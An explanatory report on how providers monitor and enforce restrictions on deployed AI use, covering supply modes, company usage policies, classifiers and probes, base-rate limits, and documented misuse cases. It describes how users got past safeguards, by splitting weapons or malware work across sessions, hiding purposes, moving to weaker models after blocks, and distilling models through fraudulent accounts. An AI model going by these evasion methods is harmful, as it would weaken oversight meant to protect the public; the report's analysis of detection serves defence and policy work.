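# Monitoring how deployed AI systems are used after release

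## What does it mean to check how an AI system is used?

Monitoring deployed AI systems means finding out what people do with a model after a company releases it. Often the aim is to check compliance with an end-use restriction, which is a rule in a contract, company policy, law or treaty that forbids or narrows some use. The end use is the job a system actually does for somebody, as distinct from all the jobs it could do. A system's abilities are easier to examine than its end use, because a laboratory can test before release whether a model is capable of writing malware, but nobody can establish whether a particular customer had it write malware last month unless somebody observed that use.

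Other industries have long monitored their products after sale. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of drugs across the population. Stein and Dunlop (2024) drew that comparison in *Safe beyond sale*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They concluded that most governments did not know whether their own courts or utility companies were using AI.

Disputes over AI use repeatedly involve three restrictions: no military targeting without human control, no help with biological weapons, and no autonomous cyber operations, in which a model finds and breaks into computer systems with little human direction. A checker would have to find out different things for each, as the wording of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the published rules of the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates.

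The general policy bans all software for weapons targeting, fire control or engagement. A narrower rule that only requires human control over targeting is harder to check, because it depends on whether a person decided to strike, which happens outside the model. The policy also forbids, among other things, modifying a biological agent to make it more lethal or transmissible. The subject of a request is more informative here, though legitimate researchers ask about the same organisms, and Anthropic lets life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards. The ban on breaking into networks depends on whether the system's owner has agreed, so the same probe of a server could be a paid security test or a crime.

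### Who holds the model and who runs it

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, which training adjusts until the network performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. A product such as ChatGPT consists of one or more models plus a chat interface, web access, content filters and other software. Filters and logging are usually part of that other software, so someone who obtains only the weights gets neither.

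The provider is the company that makes a model available and sets the terms of use. The host is the company or body whose computers run the model. The operator is the person, firm or state body that directs it to a task. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles, and the difficulty of checking how a model is used depends in large part on who fills each role. Models are commonly supplied in four ways.

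When a model is deployed through an application programming interface (API), its weights stay on machines that the provider or its host controls, and users send requests over a network. Every request passes through those machines, so the provider or host can keep a usage log, which is a stored record of requests and outputs or of facts about them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists what a developer in this position can do: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. But if a customer builds a product on top of the API, the provider sees the product's traffic and may know little about the people using it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation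 Concordia AI, describes API providers' view of actual downstream use as narrow.

A customer can also rent the model from a cloud company, along with storage and servers. The cloud company then holds the model's weights on its machines and is best placed to keep a record of use. How much the provider sees depends on the arrangement between the two companies. The Israeli military bought OpenAI's models this way, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to an Associated Press investigation, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). OpenAI said that it had no partnership with that military. Both statements can be true, because a company can write the rules for a model without dealing directly with the customer who is supposed to follow them. Anthropic's policy likewise covers customers who reach Claude through cloud companies.

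On-premises deployment puts the model on computers that the customer controls. These may be in a bank's data centre or on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside systems and is common for classified work. The customer has the weights, runs the machines and keeps any logs. A provider can also be unable to see how its model is used in military systems when a third company supplies the platform. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic told a US appeals court that once the Department of War deploys Claude operationally through a partner's platform, Anthropic has no continuing access to the model, cannot run monitoring tools on it and cannot directly see what the Department does with it. Anthropic had an interest in stressing this, because the Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk, partly on the theory that it might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war.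 The court upheld the label in September 2026 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The following month, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider the 2–1 ruling (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. Any number of hosts can run the model, most of them unknown to the developer, and each decides whether to keep a log. Tse and colleagues write that developers lose the ability to observe or trace what becomes of the model, and that nobody can take an open release back. Some operators use no host at all. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which deals with civilians who use AI in wartime hacking, describes politically motivated hackers running publicly available agent software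 on their own hardware, with no company in between that could record anything.

However, not everyone who uses an open-weight model downloads it. The largest ones take a lot of computing power and some expertise to run, and many people prefer to send their requests to a company that hosts a copy. That company can log the requests, as the provider of any other API can. How a model is supplied therefore depends on the particular deployment, and a single model can be offered in all four ways at once.

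### What a check needs

Checking how an AI system is used requires a record of that use. Whoever is checking needs access to the record, some reason to trust it, and the ability to tell from it what the use was for.

Checking how a system is used requires a record of that use. One log entry may be enough to prove a breach, but showing that no breach took place requires records from every copy of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls monitoring inference difficult for this reason, and suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watching the data centre closely. Someone also needs a motive to keep the records. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* proposes that platforms hosting AI agents log how finely each operator had configured an operation, but concedes that the platforms have little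 reason to do so, because such logs bring in no revenue and could draw regulators' attention if an operation turned out to be hostile.

Better record-keeping solves only part of the problem of determining the purpose for which an AI system is used. Arms inspectors have often been able to measure what they cared about. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, they had equipment that distinguished one type of missile from another by its neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to argue that AI has no comparable physical test for future harm.

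Suppose an analyst in a military intelligence unit gives a model the transcript of an intercepted phone call and asks for an English translation with every place name marked. In the call, two men discuss getting a truck to a bridge before dawn. One office puts the translation into a warning that diplomats use to try to prevent a possible attack. In another office, software matches the bridge to coordinates and adds them to a strike list that no person reviews.

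Under the terms that Anthropic announced for selected government agencies in 2024, the first office is within the rules and the second would be in breach. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* made an exception for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including advance warning of military activity, but kept the ban on designing or using weapons. The two analysts typed the same request and got the same answer, so complete logs of the two exchanges would be identical. The same would be true if a relief agency planning a convoy and a targeting cell both asked for a count of the vehicles in a satellite image of a depot, as they might.

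The Associated Press investigation describes a similar real case. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance, and that staff could then cross-check the material with the military's own targeting systems. The reporters also saw from internal company data that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023, and that it relied heavily on transcription and translation tools. But they learned how the translations could be used in targeting from the officer, who worked with the systems. The military said that its analysts examine possible targets independently, together with high-ranking officers. If that is accurate, the military might have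 complied throughout with a rule that required only human control, and usage figures could not settle whether it had.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests how models respond to intent. It uses sets of prompts in which the underlying task and the area of possible harm stay fixed while the intent changes from benign to ambiguous to malicious. The test works because the prompts were written to include clues to the intent, which an operator with something to hide would leave out.

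Context such as the name on an account, earlier requests, or a customer's standing instructions to the model can make one purpose much more likely than another. A model working as an agent, using software tools to carry out a long task step by step, also leaves a longer record than one that translates a page of text. This is probably why it is easier to recognise a network intrusion from a log than a contribution to targeting, although the log may still not show whether the network's owner had agreed to the intrusion.

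### Who is checking

How much a checker can see, and how far it can trust what it sees, depends on who is checking. A provider checking its own API customers reads its own log, and if it has doubts, it can ask the customer to explain or can close the account. A host may hold only metadata, such as the account, time, volume and payment, without the content of the requests. It might then be able to notice a sudden surge in use by a military customer but not tell what the surge was for.

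The operator's home government can in principle pass a law that compels companies to hand over records. Stein and Dunlop found in 2024 that governments generally did not yet have such powers over information about AI use. Checking is harder when the operator is that government's own army, because the state is checking itself and outsiders have to rely on whatever independence its courts, legislature or inspectors have.

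A foreign state or an international body is in the weakest position to check how an AI system is used, because it has no contract with the customer and usually no legal power over the company. It could test the products on public sale, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that this would miss non-public deployments, and that a dishonest company might recognise the tests and answer them differently. It could also ask for the logs, but *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that companies fear for their trade secrets and states fear exposing weaknesses in their military systems, so even a state that has kept its promises may refuse to open the records that would prove it. Proposals for checks between states try to solve this problem with special hardware and cryptography.

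The same evidence can therefore be good enough for one checker and of little use to another. In the intercepted call example, the provider might accept the army's written assurance that an officer reviews every target, and renew the contract. A parliamentary committee in the same country might want to question the officer. A rival government would have little reason to believe either its adversary's army or the company passing on the assurance, which is subject to that adversary's laws.

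The table shows where the difficulties lie in meeting each of the three conditions, for each of the four ways of supplying an AI system. It does not show how far those difficulties can be overcome.

| Way of supply | Does a record exist? | Can a reader tell the purpose? | Can the checker get the record and trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | The provider or host can log every request | Only from the text, the account and the pattern of requests | The provider may have its own log; others depend on the provider or host |
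| Rented cloud | The cloud company can log; the provider's share depends on their arrangement | As with an API, though the customer's other cloud activity may add context | Others depend on the cloud company and on what it has promised the customer |
| On-premises | The customer can log | The customer knows the purpose and may or may not write it down | The customer would have to open its systems and show that the log is complete |
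| Open weights | Only if whoever runs a given copy keeps one | Perhaps only to the operator | The checker first has to find the copy |

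## Which uses do AI companies forbid, and what can they do about a breach?

Most customers encounter end-use restrictions in an acceptable use policy, the provider's published list of permitted and forbidden uses, which they accept as part of the contract or licence. Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. The table compares both with Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), the April 2025 version of the code of conduct that Microsoft applies to business customers of its AI services, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a family of downloadable models.

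| Company | Weapons and military use | Surveillance | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans designing, making or operating weapons, including arming drones | Bans tracking people without consent, and names battlefield management as an example | Bans breaking into systems without the owner's authorisation |
| OpenAI | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons; national security uses need approval | Bans unauthorised monitoring of individuals and live biometric identification in public | Bans breaching another's system and malicious cyber activity |
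| Google | Names neither weapons nor the military; bans facilitating violence | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | Bans malware, phishing and disruption of services |
| Microsoft | Does not name weapons; bans any use that can inflict harm | Bans unlawful surveillance, and persistent tracking without valid consent | Bans support for unlawful attacks and malware campaigns |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Bans uses related to the military or warfare | Bans espionage in the same clause | Bans creating malicious code |

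A clause is easiest to enforce from a log when it forbids an act that appears in the request or the answer, as do Anthropic's ban on fire-control software and Microsoft's ban on building face databases from indiscriminately scraped images. Other clauses forbid a purpose. Anthropic does not let customers compile a dossier on someone to harass or surveil them, but a dossier for a job interview may contain the same facts. Still other clauses depend on wording that somebody has to interpret, such as Microsoft's ban on "unlawful" surveillance, or its requirement of "appropriate human oversight" wherever an application's decisions could injure people.

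Suppose again that a military intelligence unit has a model translate an intercepted phone call. Under Meta's Llama 4 policy, the translation is probably a breach whatever the unit does with it, because the clause covers uses related to the military. Under OpenAI's policy, it is a breach unless OpenAI has approved the customer and the use, so a reviewer could start from a list of approved customers. Under Microsoft's code, the answer would depend largely on whether a person oversaw any resulting strike. To call it a breach, Google would have to argue that the translation facilitated violence. The July 2025 terms of Google Cloud (2025), since replaced, listed deadly violence as an example of illegal activity, so it is doubtful whether they covered a lawful use of force.

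Broad bans are easier to check, but they also forbid many harmless uses. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that an electric utility may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, because the policy excludes the operation of critical infrastructure. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also had a broad ban at first, excluding all military use in the licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024. A month later, it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that places no limits on use.

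### How the military bans loosened

OpenAI prohibited military use outright until January 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the company had removed the ban, which The Intercept noticed first. OpenAI told the newspaper that it still did not allow anyone to use its tools to harm people or develop weapons, but that some national security work fitted its mission. It gave the example of a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software. In its changelog, OpenAI describes the revision of 10 January 2024 only as an effort to be clearer and more specific to each service, so a customer who read only the changelog would not have learned that the military ban had been removed.

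Meta followed in November 2024, when it opened its Llama models to US agencies working on defence and national security and to their contractors. It made an exception for them and kept the military clause in its public policy, where it remained when Llama 4 came out the next year.

In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge had limited what Google itself would design and deploy. The rules that users of its generative AI must follow are in a separate policy, which dates from December 2024 and did not change when Google dropped the pledge.

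OpenAI has since gone well beyond cybersecurity. Under its principles for national security partnerships, it refuses to support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without appropriate human judgment, but it does not categorically exclude targeting or offensive operations. People can exercise appropriate judgment without deciding on every action, by setting in advance what type of target a system may engage, for how long and in what area. A system could apparently pick individual targets within those limits and still comply, provided that humans kept real control and remained accountable. Anyone checking compliance would need to see the orders that set the limits as well as the model's outputs.

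Anthropic's public policy, by contrast, has become stricter. The company added a section on attacks against computers and networks in its *Usage policy update* (2025). The weapons clause in force in April 2026, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), dealt mainly with designing, acquiring and delivering weapons. The November text explicitly adds targeting, fire control and the arming of drones. The stricter wording applies to the general public, but governments can negotiate different terms.

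### Exceptions for governments and bans by ownership

Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that adapt its restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, and each one covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Its earlier policy required approval for national security and intelligence work, and the November 2026 version extends the requirement to law enforcement. Meta invites government agencies and their partners to submit written requests.

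An outsider who has only the public policy therefore cannot tell whether a military use is a breach or an approved exception. Companies sometimes publish part of the private terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines, including one against directing autonomous weapons. But the contract language reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* permits "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and safety protocols.

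Some restrictions depend on who the customer is rather than what it does. Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy bars users in several countries, including China and Russia. In September 2025 the company extended the rule to firms more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those firms operate. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

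To enforce this kind of ban, a provider needs to establish where the customer is and who owns it, but can ignore the purpose of the work. Customers can lie about their location and owners, or buy access through a reseller. OpenAI now requires any service to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, and Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale.

One objection to any limit on government customers is that a private company should not decide what an elected government may do. Company executives do not answer to courts and voters as ministers and generals do. OpenAI accepts much of this. It writes in its principles that accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private actors, should settle how governments use AI, though it keeps its own list of uses it will not support.

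The usual reply is that a supplier may choose its terms and a buyer may go elsewhere. Amodei agreed that the Department of War makes military decisions and was free to pick another contractor. Anthropic was declining to supply its models for two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This reply is weaker where only a handful of companies make comparable models, since a use would in effect be banned if they all refused it. It also depends on the government behaving like an ordinary buyer. Amodei wrote that the Department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to force it to remove the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry. ConductAtlas (2026) dates the label to 27 February, the day after Amodei's statement.

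The disagreement is about lawful uses that the supplier finds objectionable. The Department insisted on "any lawful use". As an example, Amodei said that US agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract for any lawful use would allow this unless the law changed, but Anthropic's terms would not. The objection is strongest against a company that vetoes particular operations, which Amodei said Anthropic had never tried to do, and much weaker against terms that both sides accepted before the work began.

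### From refusal to lawsuit

The mildest response to a forbidden request is for the model to refuse it. Refusing also requires the least knowledge, because the content of the request can be enough. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that many developers describe training on human feedback as a way to reduce outputs that would violate their policies. Anthropic also runs filters that block some answers, and tells users that a block does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

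Refusal works badly against someone who divides a project into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an Iranian user building malware to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less reliable when the user spread the work over small, separate sessions.

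To warn a customer, the provider must connect the request to an account and have some reason to suspect a violation. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) provided for a warning or a change to the customer's safety settings, and the current policy adds throttling, which slows or limits use. A warning suits a customer who has misread the rules. It also alerts a deliberate offender that the provider has noticed.

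A provider needs more confidence to suspend or close an account, because it may be cutting off an innocent customer. OpenAI lets users appeal. The provider also needs to identify other accounts belonging to the same people. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days.

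Closing an account does not disable what the customer has already built. One customer used Claude to help design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, aimed at mobile networks with roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran local models on the customer's own computers, so Anthropic's ban ended the customer's design work with Claude but left the platform running.

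A report to the authorities is useful only if it includes some information about who or where the user is and some authority can act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise in their policies to report child sexual abuse material. Neither policy contains a similar promise about weapons, although Anthropic passes some of its findings to governments.

A lawsuit requires more of the provider than any other response to a breach. The provider needs a named defendant within a court's jurisdiction, proof that the defendant accepted the terms, and evidence of the breach that it is willing to present in court. It can get little of this from an anonymous account that connects through a rented server.

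A company can take few of these steps once it has released a model's weights for download. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* obliges users to follow the acceptable use policy, but Meta states that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a model that somebody else runs. Downloaded copies keep the refusals Meta trained into the model, but Meta cannot tighten them later. It has no account through which to warn or suspend a user. It can terminate the licence, though the copy will still run. If Meta heard of a breach from a journalist or a former employee, it could tell the authorities, but the only sanction it could pursue itself would be a lawsuit.

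A company that hosts a copy of a model for others can still close their accounts. Meta also hosts models this way, and its API terms, archived by ConductAtlas, let it keep content to detect violations. For some newer weights, Meta has given up even the right to make a claim over misuse. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced that Meta had released that model under Apache 2.0, another standard open-source licence without restrictions on use.

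### Six conventional-weapons cases

Anthropic describes six cases in which people used Claude for conventional weapons work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic found these cases through its own investigations, whereas governments, UN panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered such work from recovered hardware and public sources.

The Yemeni case came closest to a working weapon. A cell in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. It used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code, with one instance writing the code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions.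 It test-fired a rocket, and within hours its members returned to ask Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with government and industry partners. By then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude.

A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, worked on a swarm of explosive drones. The onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation with no human involved. The team loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards but tested the swarm only in simulation. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work. The members said the Russian defence ministry funded them, which Anthropic could not verify.

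One of the Chinese users built software to plan how to jam an opponent's radars and suppress its air defences. The software ranked targets and assigned aircraft to jam them. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked this user to Chinese research institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences, and banned the accounts. The user had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, and Anthropic's ban could not cut off access to that model.

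A second Chinese user, posing as a manufacturer in the US defence sector, drafted a fire-control specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer but could not identify which one. It banned the account under both its weapons rule and its regional rule. The third user gathered public information about American microwave weapons and their suppliers for briefings to senior officials. Collecting public information is harder to classify as weapons development, but the regional rule alone would have justified closing that account.

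Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it is the only source for most of the details, so readers cannot estimate from them how much weapons work the company missed. None involved a government customer with a negotiated contract. The cases are evidence that a provider can enforce its rules against outsiders who had no permission to use the service, which is easier than holding an approved military customer to its terms.

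In the remaining Russian case, whether the use was a breach depended most on its purpose. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find Chinese intermediaries for European goods, including German magnetometers supposedly meant for biomedical work. Anthropic noted that the individual requests, for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, looked mundane. But the manager had also used Claude to write briefings for a director that described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. If the manager had written those briefings elsewhere, Anthropic would have had much less evidence to find. Anthropic banned the account and began watching for attempts to open new ones.

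## What can a provider detect when its model runs behind an API?

A provider that runs its model behind an API can examine every request before answering it. Software has to do nearly all of this, because there are too many requests for people to read. Much of what is publicly known about this comes from Anthropic, whose reports on misuse describe how it finds forbidden uses and how it responds.

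### From sign-up to ban

Before a customer sends a first prompt, the provider may already have their email address, payment card and a network address that suggests which country they are in. Anthropic uses such metadata to look for proxy services, which resell access to people in places it does not serve. If an account shows signs of resale or of an unsupported location, Anthropic can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. Account checks help much less when somebody steals a legitimate customer's access. ShinyHunters is a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. Its affiliates stole AI access keys during their break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

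A classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories such as permitted and forbidden, can check both the request and the answer and block either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes classifiers on Anthropic's most capable models that immediately block work such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. For security work that both attackers and defenders do, Anthropic now sends the riskier requests through a programme that verifies security professionals.

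Other detectors examine the model's internal activity. A model converts text into lists of numbers as it runs, and a probe is a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany a particular activity, such as malware writing. Probes need little extra computation because the model produces the numbers anyway, and they may detect a subject that the user has disguised through wording. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic has extended its probes to behaviour typical of high-risk accounts, but they give no error rates.

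A provider can also review whole sessions, or everything an account has done, to find patterns that aren't visible in any single exchange. It can do this only if it has kept the text, which some customers' contracts don't allow. A provider can start a review without an alarm to prompt it. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm.

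Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people. Anthropic traced a Chinese contractor who had Claude write government briefings on dissidents to a second group of accounts, which shared infrastructure with the first. Such links can mislead, since unrelated customers of one proxy service may share its machines. Some of the accounts that the Chinese technology company Alibaba used to reach Claude also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

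People still have to decide what the evidence means. In May 2026 a classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants proposed to find mutations that would make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's staff chose to investigate further, partly because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. They uncovered the covert platform for virologists whose operator returned within days of being banned.

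Anthropic told government authorities and the other affected AI companies about that platform. When it found a network of deceptive dating apps, it also gave Apple and Google details that could help them identify the apps in their stores. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for the figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reflects more threats, better detection or a greater willingness to call the police.

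### An illustration of the base-rate problem

A classifier that looks accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider handles 100 million conversations a day and 10 of them are gravely harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it flags about 100,000 harmless conversations and 9 or 10 harmful ones. A second stage, perhaps a slower and more expensive model, then reviews the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. That leaves about 1,000 false alarms and 9 real cases.

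| Stage | Harmful conversations flagged per day | Harmless conversations flagged per day | Real cases among the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 9 or 10 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 10,500 |
| Second stage | About 9 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 120 |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, a provider with only the first classifier would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. The second stage reduces this to about 21. But ten minutes is optimistic for a session in which an AI agent worked for hours. At an hour per alarm, the provider would need about 126 reviewers even with the second stage. Some of them would have to know enough virology or network security to recognise the one real case among more than a hundred plausible ones.

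The second stage also discards about one real case a day. Including the cases the first classifier misses, roughly 530 gravely harmful conversations a year would never reach a reviewer. The provider could loosen the second stage to keep more real cases, but this would produce more false alarms and require more staff.

The problem arises because the harm is rare. If 100,000 of the day's conversations were attempts to write phishing emails, the same first classifier would catch 95,000 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so nearly half its alarms would be real. If only 10 conversations were harmful, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless conversation in ten million for half its alarms to be real.

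A provider can tolerate many false alarms if each one only blocks an answer. Blocking one harmless conversation in a thousand is a nuisance, but closing the accounts of 100,000 innocent users a day would soon ruin the business. It therefore makes sense to let software block answers automatically, but to require more evidence for a ban and still more for a report to the police.

Real systems may do better or worse than the illustration. A classifier has many chances to flag somebody who works on a weapon for weeks, but it also has many chances to wrongly flag a vaccine laboratory that asks about the same virus every day. Both stages may also tend to flag that laboratory, in which case the second would remove fewer false alarms than its performance on other material suggests. A provider cannot easily check the 95% figure against live traffic, because it would have to find the harmful conversations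 that its system missed. It has to rely largely on test prompts and past cases, which may not resemble what the next attacker writes.

### What providers have caught

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

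Most of the 832 users wanted help with preparation. Malware was the focus for 560 of them, while only 54 used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had entered. Those 54 scored higher on average than the rest. The share of accounts rated medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more requests that implied the user was already inside someone's network.

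Counting suspicious techniques was a poor way to find the most dangerous users. The median account used 16 techniques. A state-linked spying campaign that received the maximum score of 100 used 30, and several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction. A classifier that assesses each request separately could easily miss this, and Anthropic is developing signals for such chains of automated actions.

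The study cannot show how much cyber misuse Anthropic failed to catch. It includes only accounts that Anthropic had already banned and that had enough detail for the researchers to classify. A careful attacker would be missing from the data, either because Anthropic never noticed the account or because it learned too little about it. Any count of bans has the same limitation. If a company bans twice as many accounts next year, there may be more attackers, or the company may have become better at finding them.

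Anthropic's September 2026 report covers two other kinds of misuse, biological research and the unauthorised copying of its models. Developers copy a model through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. This is a normal technique when the stronger model's owner agrees, but Anthropic says seven Chinese AI developers did it covertly.

It is hard to tell from the report how long any of this activity went on before Anthropic noticed. The company mostly gives the period over which it counted activity, and seldom the dates when the activity began and was first detected.

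| Case | Period given | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya platform | Banned in May 2026, active again within days | Dozens of researchers |
| Avian influenza researcher | Several weeks | Thousands of messages |
| Reseller used for a poxvirus grant | A matter of days; the grant took about an hour | Tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen customers |
| Venom and toxin researchers | Banned in May 2026, no start date | Not given |
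| Copying by Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million exchanges |
| Copying by Moonshot | May to July 2026 | More than 23 million exchanges |
| Copying by DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | More than 12.1 million exchanges |
| Copying by Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| Copying by Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | More than 400,000 exchanges |

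The copying campaigns ought to be among the easier kinds of misuse to detect. Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering, and at the peak they sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Stopping them was harder, because when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, abandoned an attempt to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and to a competitor's, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

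Most of the evidence for these campaigns comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but there is some outside support. In the week the report came out, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

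The biological cases involved much smaller volumes, and the texts were harder to judge. The influenza researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, including mutations linked to spread through the air. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher switched to two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and continued for weeks. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited, mostly clerical help. If that is right, the classifiers reduced the harm but didn't stop the project, and someone still had to find the account.

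Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, drafted the whole poxvirus grant application, including the central hypothesis and the dosing, and the classifiers did not block it. The application proposed to study genes that disable the immune response, and to delete one of them so that the virus would cause less disease in mice. The findings could help somebody weaken a virus or preserve the same function in a more dangerous one.

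The two researchers working on venoms and toxins also met little resistance. Anthropic had designed its biological classifier mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, but these two were specialists working on new compounds, largely for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the identity of a bacterial toxin vague in progress reports to a national research programme. Anthropic eventually banned both for using Claude from unsupported countries. It could more easily establish where they were than what they or their governments meant to do with the molecules.

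Operators' internal paperwork can expose an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. They mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. A classifier that looked only for propaganda would have found little, but the internal reports described the operation.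 Such reports are imperfect evidence, since people may exaggerate their success to a superior.

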